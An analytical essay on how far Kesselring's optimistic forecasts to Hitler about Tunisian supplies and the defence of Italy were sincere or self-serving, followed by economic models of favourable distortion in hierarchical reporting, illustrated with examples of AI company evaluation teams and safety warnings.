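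Kesselring had therefore argued a doubtful case, but openly and alongside the warning it was meant to answer. He may have been unable to suppress the warning anyway. Howe writes that the memorandum went to Kesselring, who passed on its contents, while Playfair and colleagues write that Rommel himself also sent the papers to the OKW and Comando Supremo. In both accounts, Hitler's staff received Rommel's case.

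Hitler was displeased. According to Howe, he answered that a withdrawal into a small bridgehead would be the beginning of the end, and he was surprised that an army which had asked to retreat to the Mareth Line now wanted to go further north. He had misremembered the request, since Rommel had asked to retreat to the Gabes Gap, which is north of the Mareth Line. Rommel's reputation as a defeatist probably did not help him either.

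Hitler then criticized Kesselring over the state of supplies. He refused to accept the length of the front or the shortage of small cargo craft as an excuse, and told Jodl to remind Kesselring that he had promised a solution as early as the end of 1942. Howe's wording leaves it unclear whether Kesselring made the promise then or promised results by then, but Kesselring's headquarters did give Hitler a supply plan at a conference in the week before Christmas. Hitler approved the limited attacks and demanded that the rate of supply double and later triple.

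At his situation conference on 4 March, Hitler also blamed the loss of fuel on the slovenliness of Kesselring's air force and the navy's casual handling of ships. On 21 February Allied aircraft had sunk a tanker carrying 5,400 tons of fuel, between a third and a half of all the fuel loaded for Africa that month. So when Hitler sided with Kesselring against a retreat, he knew that one of Kesselring's promises had failed and was angry about it. This fits discounting much better than filtering. It also suggests that Kesselring had reason then to fear being blamed for the supply failure. Agreeing with Rommel that the armies could not hold would have meant admitting how serious that failure was.

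Hitler could also have believed the warning and still decided to stay. According to Hammond, Hitler, Mussolini and Keitel agreed in early March to hold Tunisian territory for as long as possible while they strengthened the defences of Italy. Holding out could gain time for this even if the armies eventually lost.

Hitler did not reject everything Rommel asked for. After seeing him on 10 March, Rommel wrote to von Arnim that the troops without motor transport could withdraw from the Mareth Line to the Gabes Gap, as long as the mobile units stayed and fought. Von Arnim issued the orders on 14 March with the OKW's approval. But Ambrosio angrily forbade the move, and on 17 March Comando Supremo ordered the army to defend the whole Mareth zone to the last. Messe had to abandon the Mareth Line eleven days later.

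### The promise for March

While the high command was considering Rommel's memorandum, the people responsible for shipping were calculating how much could reach Tunisia. Heigl's minimum of 69,000 tons was the amount that had to arrive. In early February Comando Supremo's chief transport officer had calculated that he could ship 70,000 to 82,000 tons a month. The planners assumed that the Allies would sink a quarter of it, leaving 52,500 to 61,500 tons, so by their own figures the Axis could not meet even the minimum.

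Kesselring nevertheless recommended to Ambrosio on 7 March that they raise shipments to 120,000 tons a month, which allowed for losing a third on the way and landing 80,000. He also promised about 50,000 tons for the first half of March. Eleven days into the month, he estimated that the convoys had brought about 10,000 tons, with another 19,000 on the way and 3,500 due to leave port on 14 March. Even if every ship had got through, the total would have been 32,500 tons, about two-thirds of the promised amount. Howe takes these figures from the OKW's war diary and the minutes of a talk between Kesselring and Mussolini, so Kesselring does not seem to have hidden the shortfall from his superiors.

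He worked hard to reduce it. On 12 March, when a ship loaded with fuel and ammunition did not reach Tunisia, he had crews unload all the small craft due to cross that night and fill them with petrol and munitions. He persuaded the Italians to search the upper Adriatic for idle motor lighters and urged them to temporarily lift their ban on carrying fuel and munitions in the same vessel. On 28 March a large ship carrying both blew up in Naples harbour, though nobody established the cause.

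If Kesselring softened bad news in Tunisia, he probably did so after an angry meeting with von Arnim on 10 March. Von Arnim, who had just succeeded Rommel, told him that the centre of the front was weak, that the Allies would soon attack in force in the south, and that they were bound to break through somewhere. He stressed the shortage of ammunition. Kesselring retorted that commanders had made the same complaint at El Alamein and had then left 12,000 tons of ammunition behind.

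The next day Kesselring told Mussolini that the troops were well placed to meet the attack, provided they got enough ammunition and fuel. Gafsa, a town on the inland flank, seemed to be in no danger. His report to the OKW was also fairly hopeful. Howe's summary of it includes the ammunition shortage and the low morale of Messe's troops, but not von Arnim's prediction of a breakthrough. A summary is weak evidence of what a report left out, and Kesselring clearly did not believe the prediction. Playfair and colleagues judge him more harshly, saying he gave Mussolini "doses of soothing syrup". By 19 March Messe was reporting superior Allied forces at Gafsa.

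On 14 March Kesselring attended a conference with Hitler, who dismissed an Italian proposal of 80,000 tons of supplies a month as inadequate and said that Tunisia needed 150,000 to 200,000. Hitler thought the solution was more ships and better organisation, which only the German navy could provide. He sent its new commander, Admiral Karl Dönitz, to Rome to arrange this. Dönitz got the Italians to accept German officers in their naval headquarters and more German guns on their ships, but he could not replace lost ships fast enough.

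### What arrived, and how the campaign ended

The table sets the promises beside the tonnage that reached Tunisia. The German figures include cargo that came by air.

| Month | Promise or target (tons) | Arrived: *Axis Troop and Supply Shipments* (German records) | Arrived: Hammond (Italian records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1942 | – | 13,208 | 34,339 |
| December 1942 | – | 24,940 | 60,619 |
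| January 1943 | 60,000 | 35,505 | 70,193 |
| February 1943 | 60,000 | 32,966 | 60,038 |
| March 1943 | 50,000 in the first half | 29,267 | 49,361 |
| April 1943 | 80,000, after expected losses | 23,017 | 28,623 |
| May 1943 | – | 2,673 | 3,359 |

None of these figures is exact. Howe gives 46,069 tons for January in a footnote and 35,505 in his appendix. But both series fall after January, and even on the higher one it took the whole of March to deliver what Kesselring had promised for the first fortnight. The losses on the way bore out Kesselring's doubts about protecting the convoys more than his assurance. The Axis sent almost as much in March as in February, about 77,000 tons, but lost 36% of it, up from 23%. In April it could send only 48,703 tons and lost 41%.

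On 28 April von Arnim reported that his army group's supply situation was catastrophic. Two days later it had no fuel to move repaired tanks from the workshops to the front. British and American troops entered Tunis and Bizerte on 7 May. Von Arnim's staff could move their own headquarters only because someone had found a drum of petrol on a beach. The Allies captured him on 12 May, and Messe surrendered the last army the next day.

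Nobody knows exactly how many men the Allies captured. They were holding 238,243 unwounded prisoners on 25 May, according to Playfair and colleagues, who also quote the American official estimate of 275,000. Von Arnim estimated 300,000, two-thirds of them Italians.

By the middle of April the Allies had driven the Axis back to roughly the line Rommel had recommended. The ground at Enfidaville was as strong as he had hoped. The Eighth Army attacked there on 19 April, took heavy losses for very little ground, and had still not broken through when Tunis fell to an attack from the west. The shorter front as a whole held for less than a month. It might have held longer if Hitler had agreed to the withdrawal in March, because by mid-April the army had lost men and tanks further south and was receiving less than half the supplies it had received in February.

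## Hitler's choice between Kesselring and Rommel in Italy

After the defeat in Tunisia, Hitler trusted the pessimistic Rommel for a while. In May 1943 he had Rommel set up a small headquarters in Munich and plan how Germany could take over the defence of Italy if the Italians dropped out of the war. Kesselring, the senior German officer in Italy, was not told. *Hitler's Decision on the Defense of Italy*, Ralph Mavrogordato's study based mainly on captured German records, suggests that Stalingrad and Tunisia may have made Hitler less rigid, since he had listened to optimists both times.

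By November Hitler had changed his mind and given Kesselring command of all German troops in Italy. Judged only by the accuracy of the advice he took, he chose rather well. By then Kesselring had wrongly forecast that the Italians would stay loyal, but Hitler had not believed him. Kesselring had also forecast, correctly, that his troops could keep the Allies out of northern Italy for many months, and Hitler eventually acted on that.

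### Whether Italy would stay loyal

Kesselring worked closely with the Italian high command and liked Italians. According to a U.S. Army history of the Salerno landings, he believed Italy would refuse the unconditional surrender the Allies demanded. When Mussolini fell on 25 July and the king appointed Marshal Pietro Badoglio in his place, Kesselring was shocked, but he believed Badoglio's promise that the war would go on.

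Hitler did not believe it. He first wanted German troops to arrest Badoglio and the king, but settled for gradually moving more divisions into Italy. On 1 August the OKW issued a plan in case Italy defected. Kesselring would disarm the Italian troops around him and retreat north, while Rommel seized the mountain passes. Rommel would command all the German forces once the two groups linked up.

In a memorandum to Hitler and the OKW on 5 August, Kesselring wrote that "it is certain that the Italian leadership and armed forces want to cooperate" and asked for more German troops in the far south. On 15 and 16 August General Giuseppe Castellano, acting for Badoglio, secretly approached the British ambassadors in Madrid and Lisbon to negotiate an armistice and offered to help the Allies fight the Germans. On 19 August Kesselring still thought that Italian troops would do everything possible to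 frustrate an Allied attack. Italy signed the armistice on 3 September. The Allies announced it on 8 September and landed at Salerno, south of Naples, the next morning.

At least some of the Italian officers who reassured the Germans were sincere. On the evening of 8 September, General Heinrich von Vietinghoff, who commanded the German Tenth Army in the south, telephoned his Italian counterpart about a London broadcast announcing the armistice. The Italian told him in good faith that it was crude propaganda, as Martin Blumenson recounts in *The Opposition*, a chapter of the US Army's official history. Such men could tell Kesselring a good deal about the mood of the Italian army, but they could not warn him of the armistice because Badoglio had kept it secret from them.

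Hitler may not have had much better information than Kesselring. Mavrogordato writes that Hitler was convinced he had proof of the armistice talks, but Blumenson writes that the Germans had no real inkling of them. Hitler had been planning for Italian "treachery" since May, before there was any armistice offer to discover. His suspicion was correct, but this does not show that he had weighed the evidence more carefully than Kesselring.

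Hitler had good reason to be cautious. If Kesselring was wrong about the Italians, any divisions sent to the south could be cut off there. The Italians had also asked for most of the German divisions to go to southern and central Italy. According to the Allied commander's despatch in The Gazette, Hitler later accused Badoglio of scheming to draw the Germans south, where Italian troops could easily deal with them. Jodl added that more troops in the south would be harder to supply, and Hitler refused to send them.

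Kesselring offered to resign on 14 August because Hitler was ignoring his views and he knew that Rommel was due to replace him. Hitler refused. Karl Wolff, the general who headed the SS and police in occupied Italy, reportedly told Hitler that Rommel was "politically unreliable" and that Kesselring's presence would help to prevent an early Italian defection. Blumenson similarly writes that Hitler needed Kesselring to keep relations with the Italians superficially smooth. In his memoirs, Kesselring claimed that Hitler thought him "too honest for those born traitors down there". On this evidence, Hitler left Kesselring in his post partly because he was a sincere optimist whom the Italians would trust, and withheld the plans from him for much the same reason.

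### Whether the army could hold south of Rome

Kesselring wanted to make a stand on the Bernhard Line, which crossed the narrowest part of the peninsula, between Gaeta and Ortona. He estimated that 11 divisions could hold it, including two mobile ones in reserve to deal with landings on either coast. Estimates for a line in the northern Apennines, which Rommel preferred, ranged from 13 to 20 divisions.

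Kesselring also argued that if the Allies broke through in the south, the Germans could fall back to the Apennines, whereas if the Allies broke through in the Apennines, the Germans would lose the farms and factories of the Po Valley and have no good defensive ground before the Alps. A southern front would keep Allied bombers further from Germany and deny the Allies the propaganda value of capturing Rome. It would also let the Germans counterattack if the Allies moved troops from Italy to the Balkans. This last point probably impressed Hitler, who, like Kesselring, Rommel and the OKW, expected the Allies to invade the Balkans, though the Allies did not intend to.

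Rommel admitted that the Bernhard Line needed only half as many divisions as the northern one, but he objected that the Allies could land behind it and cut off the whole army. Mavrogordato thinks Rommel was still bitter about North Africa and did not want to expose another army to destruction. The disagreement therefore depended largely on whether the Allies could mount a big enough landing, and neither field marshal had the figures to settle it.

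The Allies could barely mount an amphibious landing. According to *The Shape of Things to Come*, another of Blumenson's chapters, they needed at least 58 tank landing ships in the Mediterranean but expected to be left with nine, because most were due to go to Britain for the invasion of France. General Eisenhower wrote that the Germans would quickly eliminate a small landing force, and that he could not mount a large one for a considerable time. Rommel had probably overestimated the Allies, but Kesselring could not have known this when he accepted the risk.

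### Hitler changes his mind

Kesselring got the chance to prove his point partly by accident. Hitler had ordered an ultimatum to the Italians, which he was to sign on 9 September. If they had rejected it, he would almost certainly have begun pulling the Tenth Army back towards Rome. But the Allies announced the armistice a day before he could sign, and the army was still in the south when they landed. If they had landed a few days later, it might already have been retreating.

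Kesselring did well in the first days. Within two days he got the five Italian divisions around Rome to disband. He failed to drive the Allies off the beaches at Salerno, but inflicted heavy losses and kept them out of Naples for the rest of September. *Italy Volume I*, part of New Zealand's official war history, describes how German confidence returned as Italian civilians proved more docile and Allied troops less numerous than the Germans had feared.

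On 17 September Hitler approved Kesselring's plan for a slow withdrawal but told him he wanted a longer stand on the Bernhard Line. He heard both field marshals on 30 September, and on 4 October he ordered Kesselring to make a stand on the Bernhard Line. Rommel had to send Kesselring two infantry divisions and some artillery, but Hitler also ordered him to fortify the Apennines in case Kesselring was wrong. Hitler had a political motive too, since he had installed Mussolini at the head of a puppet government and thought that losing Rome would badly damage it.

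Hitler still had not decided who would command in Italy. In mid-October the OKW drafted an order appointing Rommel, and on the 17th Hitler asked him whether he could hold south of Rome. Rommel said no, and that he did not want the responsibility. The OKW nevertheless drafted another order in his favour later that day, and on 19 October it told his headquarters that Hitler had approved the appointment. Then Jodl telephoned to say that Hitler was still putting off the decision and might have changed his mind completely.

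Hitler called in Kesselring, who was as confident as ever. Kesselring said he could keep the Allies from reaching the northern Apennines for at least six to nine months, and pointed out that the front was in much better shape than the OKW had predicted. His vigour impressed Hitler. Hitler saw Rommel once more on 5 November. The next day he had two draft orders, one appointing each man, and signed Kesselring's. Rommel went to France to inspect the coastal defences.

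Mavrogordato says that Hitler chose a strategy and that this determined the commander, while Blumenson says that the choice of commander would determine the strategy. If Hitler had already decided to defend the south, it made sense to appoint the general who thought it possible, and his choice is weak evidence of whose reports he liked. The order of 4 October supports Mavrogordato's view. But Hitler went on considering both Rommel and a retreat for weeks afterwards, and Kesselring's confident manner seems to have helped him decide.

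Some observers thought Hitler chose Kesselring out of consideration for Mussolini, or because Rommel had annoyed Hitler by interfering in Kesselring's command too early. Blumenson finds it more plausible that Hitler's opinion of the two men had changed. Rommel gained credit for being right about the Italians but lost it when the collapse he predicted in southern Italy did not happen.

### The fighting that followed

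The Allies took Rome on 4 June 1944, seven months after Kesselring's appointment, but did not attack the main German line in the northern Apennines until late August. He had predicted that they would need six to nine months to get that far, and they took about ten.

The Allies did land behind Kesselring's line, at Anzio in January 1944, as Rommel had feared. Kesselring had taken this danger seriously. According to *Salerno to Cassino*, which includes Blumenson's chapters, he had coastal defences built in the autumn and kept a division in reserve south of Rome. On 1 November he told Vietinghoff to leave the problem of landings to him. But in January he sent his reserves to stop an attack near Cassino, and a few days before the landing he told Jodl that the Allies were unlikely to attempt one in midwinter. The head of German military intelligence also thought a landing was out of the question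 for the next several weeks.

Kesselring quickly gathered troops from the Cassino front and northern Italy and contained the landing but could not destroy it. Captain Teddy D. Bitner, in a thesis on the battle, judges that Kesselring was right to commit his reserves to the main line. This seems fair, since the line might otherwise have broken, but the forecast was still wrong.

Historians have mostly admired the defence. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books points out that Kesselring contained the main British and American ground effort of the period with seldom more than 23 divisions, while Hitler never had fewer than 160 fighting the Russians. Sangster, in a 2014 doctoral thesis, questions whether Kesselring deserved his high reputation as a commander.

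Mavrogordato doubts that anyone can say whether Hitler made the right decision. He writes that Kesselring's best claim to success is that "he lost a campaign more slowly". Germany could not use the time to change the course of the war, and Rommel may have thought it pointless to sacrifice men to gain it. Even an accurate forecast of how long an army can hold out does not show that it should try. On purely military grounds, however, Mavrogordato thinks the southern line was perhaps the better choice.

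### Hitler's remarks on optimism

On 31 August 1944 Hitler said that he had always blamed Kesselring for being too optimistic, but that events had proved Rommel "totally wrong" and justified his decision to leave Kesselring in Italy. He called Kesselring an incredible political idealist but also a military optimist, and said that "military leadership without optimism is not possible".

Most English readers probably know this quotation from Blumenson, who took it from fragment 46 of the stenographers' transcripts of Hitler's conferences. Mavrogordato cites the same fragment and gives the exact date. The words are a translation of a record made at the time, so they are better evidence than what generals remembered after the war. But the transcripts once ran to more than 103,000 pages, according to a review of *Hitler and His Generals*, an edition of those that survived the burning in 1945.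 Hitler may have said something quite different about optimism on another day.

Blumenson also warns that Hitler may have been influenced by the bomb attempt on his life on 20 July, in which Rommel had been implicated. Hitler had a new reason to disparage Rommel, so his comments on Rommel's judgment deserve some suspicion. Hitler already admired Kesselring before the attempt, and had given him one of Germany's highest decorations on 19 July.

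Hitler remembered that Kesselring had been wrong about the Italians, which is presumably what he meant by "political idealist". Hitler's mistake was to draw a general rule from a single campaign. Optimism may help a commander hold a line, but it does not necessarily make his estimates more accurate, and Hitler relied on the same man both to lead the troops and to report how they were doing. An ambitious officer who heard Hitler talk this way would have known, without being threatened, what kind of report was likely to help his career.

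### Kesselring's record as a forecaster

Kesselring had a mixed record, and Italy was his best result.

| Date | What Kesselring reported or predicted | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1940 | The British fighter force was almost destroyed | It was not close to collapse; another German commander's estimate of 1,000 fighters was more accurate | Far too hopeful |
| June 1941 | His air fleet had destroyed 2,500 Soviet aircraft in a week | Göring doubted the claim and ordered a check, which found it too low | Too cautious |
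| January–March 1943 | 60,000 tons of supplies a month could reach Tunisia; the position was not desperate | Supplies reached that level for two months, on Italian figures, then fell; Tunisia was lost in May | Partly right on supplies, wrong on the position |
| August 1943 | Italy would stay loyal | Italy signed an armistice on 3 September | Wrong |
| October 1943 | The Allies would not reach the northern Apennines for at least six to nine months | They took about ten | Right |
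| January 1944 | A midwinter landing was unlikely | The Allies landed at Anzio a few days later | Wrong |

Six well-known cases are too few to measure anyone's reliability, and the Soviet figure was a count, not a forecast. The count is still useful evidence, because an officer who habitually inflated his reports to please his superiors would probably have inflated it. When Kesselring was wrong, he was nearly always too hopeful. In 1940 he used a mistaken assessment to urge Göring to launch an all-out attack on London, which went badly for the Germans.

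Mavrogordato and Blumenson both call Kesselring a natural optimist, but he could also be pessimistic. In May 1940 he and Richthofen protested when Göring promised to destroy the Allied troops at Dunkirk from the air, because their units were worn out and had too far to fly. In the summer of 1942 Rommel was more optimistic than Kesselring, the reverse of their positions a year later. Rommel wanted to chase the British into Egypt, while Kesselring wanted to capture Malta first to protect the supply route to Africa. Hitler backed Rommel, and Kesselring went along with the advance, which ended at El Alamein.

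### Fear, sincerity or ambition

Kesselring's hopeful reports about the Italians were not what Hitler wanted to hear. Hitler was sure that the Italians would betray him, and a frightened officer would have found it easy to agree. Kesselring kept contradicting him while his own influence declined, and then offered to resign. This is hard to reconcile with the usual story that Kesselring sent Hitler good news because he was afraid to send bad news.

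A little evidence points the other way. One of Hitler's stenographers recalled in *Witness to Barbarism* that only Jodl and Rommel had the nerve to object to Hitler's plans at his conferences, and that Hitler would silence them with a furious speech of up to 20 minutes. The stenographer did not name Kesselring, but Kesselring spent most of his time in Italy, so the stenographers had few chances to see him object.

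Kesselring's own words suggest he was sincere. On the night of the armistice he telegraphed Vietinghoff that the Italians had "committed basest treachery", and Blumenson says he could hardly restrain his indignation. He also kept his faith in Hitler for a long time. In March 1945, with the front collapsing, Hitler made him commander-in-chief in the west and explained the situation to him. Time's *Smiling Al*, a review of his memoirs, notes that he still called this explanation "lucid" after the war, when he had nothing to gain by flattering Hitler.

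Kesselring's memoirs are less trustworthy where his reputation was at stake. After the war he claimed that he had never intended to obey the "absurd" order to withdraw to the north, but Mavrogordato found that Kesselring's orders at the time treated the Bernhard Line as one stage in a retreat towards Rome. Kesselring also claimed that he had asked for two more tank divisions at Salerno, but Mavrogordato found no such request in the surviving records.

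Selection explains Hitler's choice in November 1943 better than fear does. Two field marshals with opposite opinions had both told him plainly what they thought, and he kept the more hopeful one in Italy. He did not always prefer good news, since he had favored Rommel's gloomier view that summer. He seems to have trusted whichever man events had most recently proved right. That habit is reasonable up to a point, but it gives a lot of weight to luck, and Kesselring had been lucky in the timing of the armistice and in the Allies' shortage of ships.

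Ambition is harder to rule out as a motive for Kesselring's optimism. He resented Rommel's growing influence, and if the army had retreated to the Apennines, Rommel would have taken over and Kesselring would probably have been sent to Norway. In August he named first one part of southern Italy and then another as the most likely place for an Allied landing. Blumenson suspects that he did this partly to get troops at Rommel's expense. A successful defence of the south would save his command, so forecasting one served his career whether or not he believed it.

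Rommel also stood to gain from his advice, since a retreat would have put him in charge. But on 17 October, when the command was almost his, he told Hitler that he could not do what Hitler wanted. This is strong evidence that he believed his advice. Kesselring never had to choose between saying what he believed about the defence of Italy and keeping his command, because the forecast he believed in favoured keeping him there.

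## Why reports become too favourable: models and arithmetic

Kesselring's record does not fully establish his motives. Economists have modelled what reports a boss would get if her subordinates had certain interests and knew certain things. These models cannot settle what happened in Tunisia, and experiments are a better guide to how often people withhold bad news. But the models show that a few assumptions are enough to make reports too favourable, and most of them do not assume that anyone is afraid.

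### Loss at each level of a hierarchy

Gordon Tullock, an economist who had spent nine years in the US Foreign Service, compared communication in a bureaucracy to whispering a message down a line of people. He wrote that the error would "increase exponentially" with the number of people in the line and the complexity of the message, according to Econlib's introduction to his work.

Garbling alone could make a report gloomy as easily as rosy. *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) offers a reason why the errors would tend to be favourable. Downs assumed that officials pursue their own interests at least part of the time, that information takes resources to obtain, and that nobody can absorb much of it. On these assumptions, officials whose promotion depends on their superiors distort what they pass upwards, and the distortions often add up from level to level. The people at the top of a tall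 hierarchy may therefore get an "overly optimistic" picture that reflects their own wishes. Downs had little room to defend these claims in a short paper, and he developed the theory in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967).

Downs wrote mainly about governments. He did not count a profit-making company as a bureaucracy, because customers judge what it makes, but he did count any department within a large company if the department's own output has no market price. An AI company's evaluation team fits this description.

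If four managers stand between the evaluation team and the chief executive, and each drops a tenth of the bad news that reaches him, 90% is left after the first manager, 81% after the second, 73% after the third and about 66% (0.9⁴) after the fourth. About a third of the bad news is lost, although each manager drops only a tenth of what he sees. Tullock's wording is a little too strong for this case, because each level adds slightly less new error than the one before, even though the surviving share shrinks exponentially. If the team found ten reasons to launch and ten to wait, and the managers reported every reason to launch, the chief executive would see ten reasons to launch and six or seven to wait.

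Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, applied similar arithmetic to orders passed down a hierarchy. If each level carries out only part of what the level above intended, the losses multiply, and beyond some size an extra layer of staff costs more than it contributes. Calvo et al. later showed that this limit depends on how bosses supervise. If employees cannot tell when someone is checking their work, the height of the hierarchy does not limit the firm's size. Their result concerns effort, but Tullock also recommended reviewing subordinates' work at random and without warning. A chief executive could do the same with reports by occasionally reading the original.

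A chief executive who knows that each manager drops a tenth of the problems can estimate how many the team found. If 20 reach her, the team probably found about 30. She still does not know what the missing ten were, and one of them may be the reason to wait. If she does not know how much each manager drops, she cannot estimate the total either. The team would have found about 25 problems if each manager dropped 5%, and about 83 if each dropped 30%.

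Downs thought this made duplicate channels and ways of by-passing the middle levels necessary, even though they look wasteful. In the example, removing two of the four managers raises the share that arrives from 66% to 81%. Keeping all four and adding a second, independent chain of the same length gives each warning an 88% chance of arriving by at least one route. Hitler's telephone calls to his field commanders gave him a second route of this kind.

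### Vague messages

Even a single messenger with perfect information may not pass it on. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on what he tells her. The sender faces no penalty for what he says, and the receiver cannot check it. Their interests only partly overlap, and she knows which way he is biased.

*Cheap talk and strategic communication*, an online tutorial, sets out the simplest version, in which the sender always wants the receiver to go a fixed amount further than the receiver would choose to go. Suppose a product manager knows a model's exact safety score, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The chief executive wants to release the model as widely as its safety justifies, so at a score of 40 she would choose a release level of 40, while the manager would want 50 and, at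 any score, always wants 10 points more than she does.

If she believed exact scores, the manager would add 10 to each of them. She would learn to subtract 10, he would add 20, and she could soon learn nothing from the numbers. But he can still credibly report "poor" for scores below 30 and "good" for scores above it. She responds to "poor" with a release level of 15 and to "good" with 65, the middle of each range. For a model that scores 20, the manager would like a level of 30, so he truthfully reports "poor", because 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is. The cutoff is 30 because at that score he wants a level of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65.

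Crawford and Sobel proved that communication takes this form in general, with the sender revealing only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the proof, but the theorem still holds. Messages can be more precise when the two people want nearly the same thing. In the example, a manager who wants only one extra point can use up to seven categories, while one who wants 25 extra points can convey nothing.

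The chief executive is right on average because she knows about the manager's slant and allows for it, so this is not a model of deception. But she loses detail, since the manager calls both a model that scores 35 and one that scores 95 "good". She cannot recover the difference by discounting the word. She would have to see the test results or ask someone with less of a slant.

Reports become too favourable in this setting when she underestimates the slant. Suppose she thinks the manager wants exactly what she wants and says "good" about anything above 50. She would then respond with a level of 75. But he actually says "good" about anything above 40, and the models he describes that way average 70, so she would be 5 points too generous every time she heard the word. Overestimating his slant would make her too strict, so suspicion helps only if it roughly matches his actual slant.

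An adviser can also share nearly all of his boss's aims and still slant his advice. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who agrees with his boss about the merits of several projects but, unlike her, sees no value in rejecting them all. He sometimes recommends the project that looks better to her, even when both would gain more from another, because she might reject the better one. A safety team that badly wants some repair approved might likewise propose the one easiest to explain.

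### Reporting what the boss already believes

Bosses often cannot find out whether a report was right. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that this can be enough to make employees conform. *Why Yes Men*, a blog post about the paper, explains the model. A boss wants to know some number. An employee can work hard and estimate it well, or take it easy and estimate it badly, and the boss cannot see which he did. She has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, she can reward good work only by comparing his answer with hers. That gives him a reason to work, but also a reason to find out what she thinks and move his answer towards it.

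The boss in this model wants an honest number, not flattery, and pays for the only sign of honesty she can observe. The employee is not afraid. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay and accept less effort in return for more honesty. He also found that the desire to conform makes centralized decision-making more likely.

In this model, reports lean towards the boss's opinion, so they are too favourable only if she is too hopeful, and a gloomy boss would get reports that were too gloomy. Kesselring does not fit the model well, since he kept contradicting Hitler about the Italians.

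A boss who understands the problem should keep her opinion to herself until she has the report, and should not let her employees confer before they submit it. *Why Yes Men* points out that real bosses with yes-men make their views plain instead. It suggests that they may want to display their dominance, or that they have bosses of their own, who will think less of a manager whose staff disagree with her. A chief executive has investors and customers to impress, and if she has announced a launch date, the evaluation team already knows what she hopes to hear.

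She cannot undo the distortion afterwards from the report alone, because it doesn't show how far the team's head moved his answer towards the one she expected. Suppose she has told everyone that she expects the safeguards to fail in 2% of attempts, and the team reports 3%. Its head would have found 4% if he moved his answer halfway towards hers, but 12% if he moved it nine-tenths of the way.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that a firm need not choose between effort and honesty, because a suitably designed "integrity contract" can secure both. This is a serious theoretical objection to Prendergast's conclusion, but it matters less for a company that never writes such a contract and decides promotions by whether the boss found someone's judgment sound.

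### Paying for early bad news

Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, asked how a boss should pay an employee who will discover halfway through a project that it may fail. The employee first decides how hard to work, which the boss cannot see. He then learns the project's chance of success, which is usually higher if he worked hard, and tells her whatever he chooses about it. Both care only about their own average gain, and she cannot pay him less than some minimum.

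If the boss does nothing that affects the project, she doesn't have to pay extra for an honest warning. She pays the employee a bonus for success and ignores his forecast when she sets his pay, so he has no reason to hide bad news. She can still use the warning to prepare, for example by licensing someone else's technology in case her own fails.

If the boss instead cancels the project, nobody will learn whether it would have succeeded, and she loses her only evidence of how hard the employee worked. She also has to pay him something for the warning, or he will keep quiet and hope the project succeeds. The contract that Levitt and Snyder derive pays most for success, less for a warning that leads to cancellation, and least for a failure that came without warning.

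Suppose the bonus is $100,000 for success, $40,000 for a warning and nothing for a failure without warning. An employee who sees a 30% chance of success can expect $30,000 if he stays silent, so he gives the warning. If he sees a 45% chance, he can expect $45,000 and stays silent. The size of the warning bonus determines how low the chance of success must fall before he warns his boss.

Levitt and Snyder show that a company leader should promise to let some projects continue even when she expects them to lose money. If a failure would cost the company as much as a success would earn, these are projects with a chance of success below 50%. Cancelling more projects means paying more for warnings, and an employee who can earn nearly as much from a cancelled project as from a successful one has less reason to work hard. If she cannot make that promise believable, warnings may become so expensive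 that she prefers not to ask for them.

Levitt and Snyder's advice to let some losing projects run should be applied to dangerous AI models only with care. In their model, the boss bears the loss herself and accepts it to get harder work on other projects. If an unsafe AI model harms people outside the company, they bear the loss instead. Levitt and Snyder also say they lacked the systematic data to test their predictions directly, and they offer anecdotes instead.

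The ranking of rewards is more widely useful. Göring faced nearly the reverse of it in November 1942, when he would have been blamed at once for refusing the Stalingrad airlift but only later for its failure. The model also explains why it helps to get the warning from someone who did not do the work. Levitt and Snyder write that independent auditors are valuable because they have no incentive to hide bad news. But an auditor who has missed a fraud does have that incentive, and so does an evaluation team that finds a flaw it overlooked in the previous model.

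If a written contract pays an employee $40,000 for a warning, the boss knows that an employee who stays silent thinks the chance of success is at least 40%. But most employees are rewarded or punished for warnings through their careers, and the boss may not know what they expect. If they expect a warning to be worth only $10,000 to them, they may stay silent even when they think the chance of success is 11%.

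### Clean reports and suppressed warnings

A simple calculation shows how suppression affects the two kinds of report a chief executive might receive. Suppose a fifth of new models have a serious flaw, and tests catch 90% of flawed models but raise a false alarm on 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are flawed, and the tests catch 180 of them and miss 20. Of the 800 sound models, 80 set off a false alarm and 720 pass. If the team reports everything, the chief executive gets 740 clean reports, 20 of which (2.7%) are for flawed models.

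Now suppose someone replaces half of the warnings with clean reports. Clean reports then cover 90 more flawed models and 40 more sound ones.

| Share of warnings suppressed | Clean reports | Chance of a flaw after a clean report | Warnings that arrive | Chance of a flaw after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 740 | 2.7% | 260 | 69% |
| Half | 870 | 12.6% | 130 | 69% |
| Nine-tenths | 974 | 18.7% | 26 | 69% |
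| All | 1,000 | 20% | 0 | – |

When someone suppresses every warning, a clean report gives the chief executive no information, and her estimate stays at the 20% she started with. This also hurts honest teams, because a team that has thoroughly tested a sound model and found nothing will meet the same suspicion as everyone else. Sun (2019), in *A Dynamic Model of Censorship*, reached a similar result in a model where someone under evaluation can pay to hide bad news. In that model, the mere possibility of hiding it hurts both the evaluator and the good people being evaluated.

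The last column of the table does not change, because suppression removes true warnings and false alarms in the same proportion. A rare warning from a frightened team is therefore just as strong evidence here as one of many warnings from a fearless team with the same tests. An executive would be wrong to dismiss it as a probable mistake because the team rarely complains, or to distrust it because the team is known to hide things, but she should discount the team's reassurances.

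This depends on true and false warnings being equally likely to be suppressed, and in practice they often won't be. A frightened team will probably hold back its doubtful warnings and report only when the evidence is overwhelming. If it suppresses half of the true warnings and nine-tenths of the false alarms, 90 true warnings and 8 false ones arrive, so a warning that arrives means a 92% chance of a flaw. The team's fear is then a reason to take its warning more seriously. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models a similar choice by an intelligence analyst, who can alert the decision-maker now or wait until she knows more. Her choice depends partly on what she thinks the decision-maker wants and partly on how much time he would need to respond, since waiting for better evidence could leave him too little.

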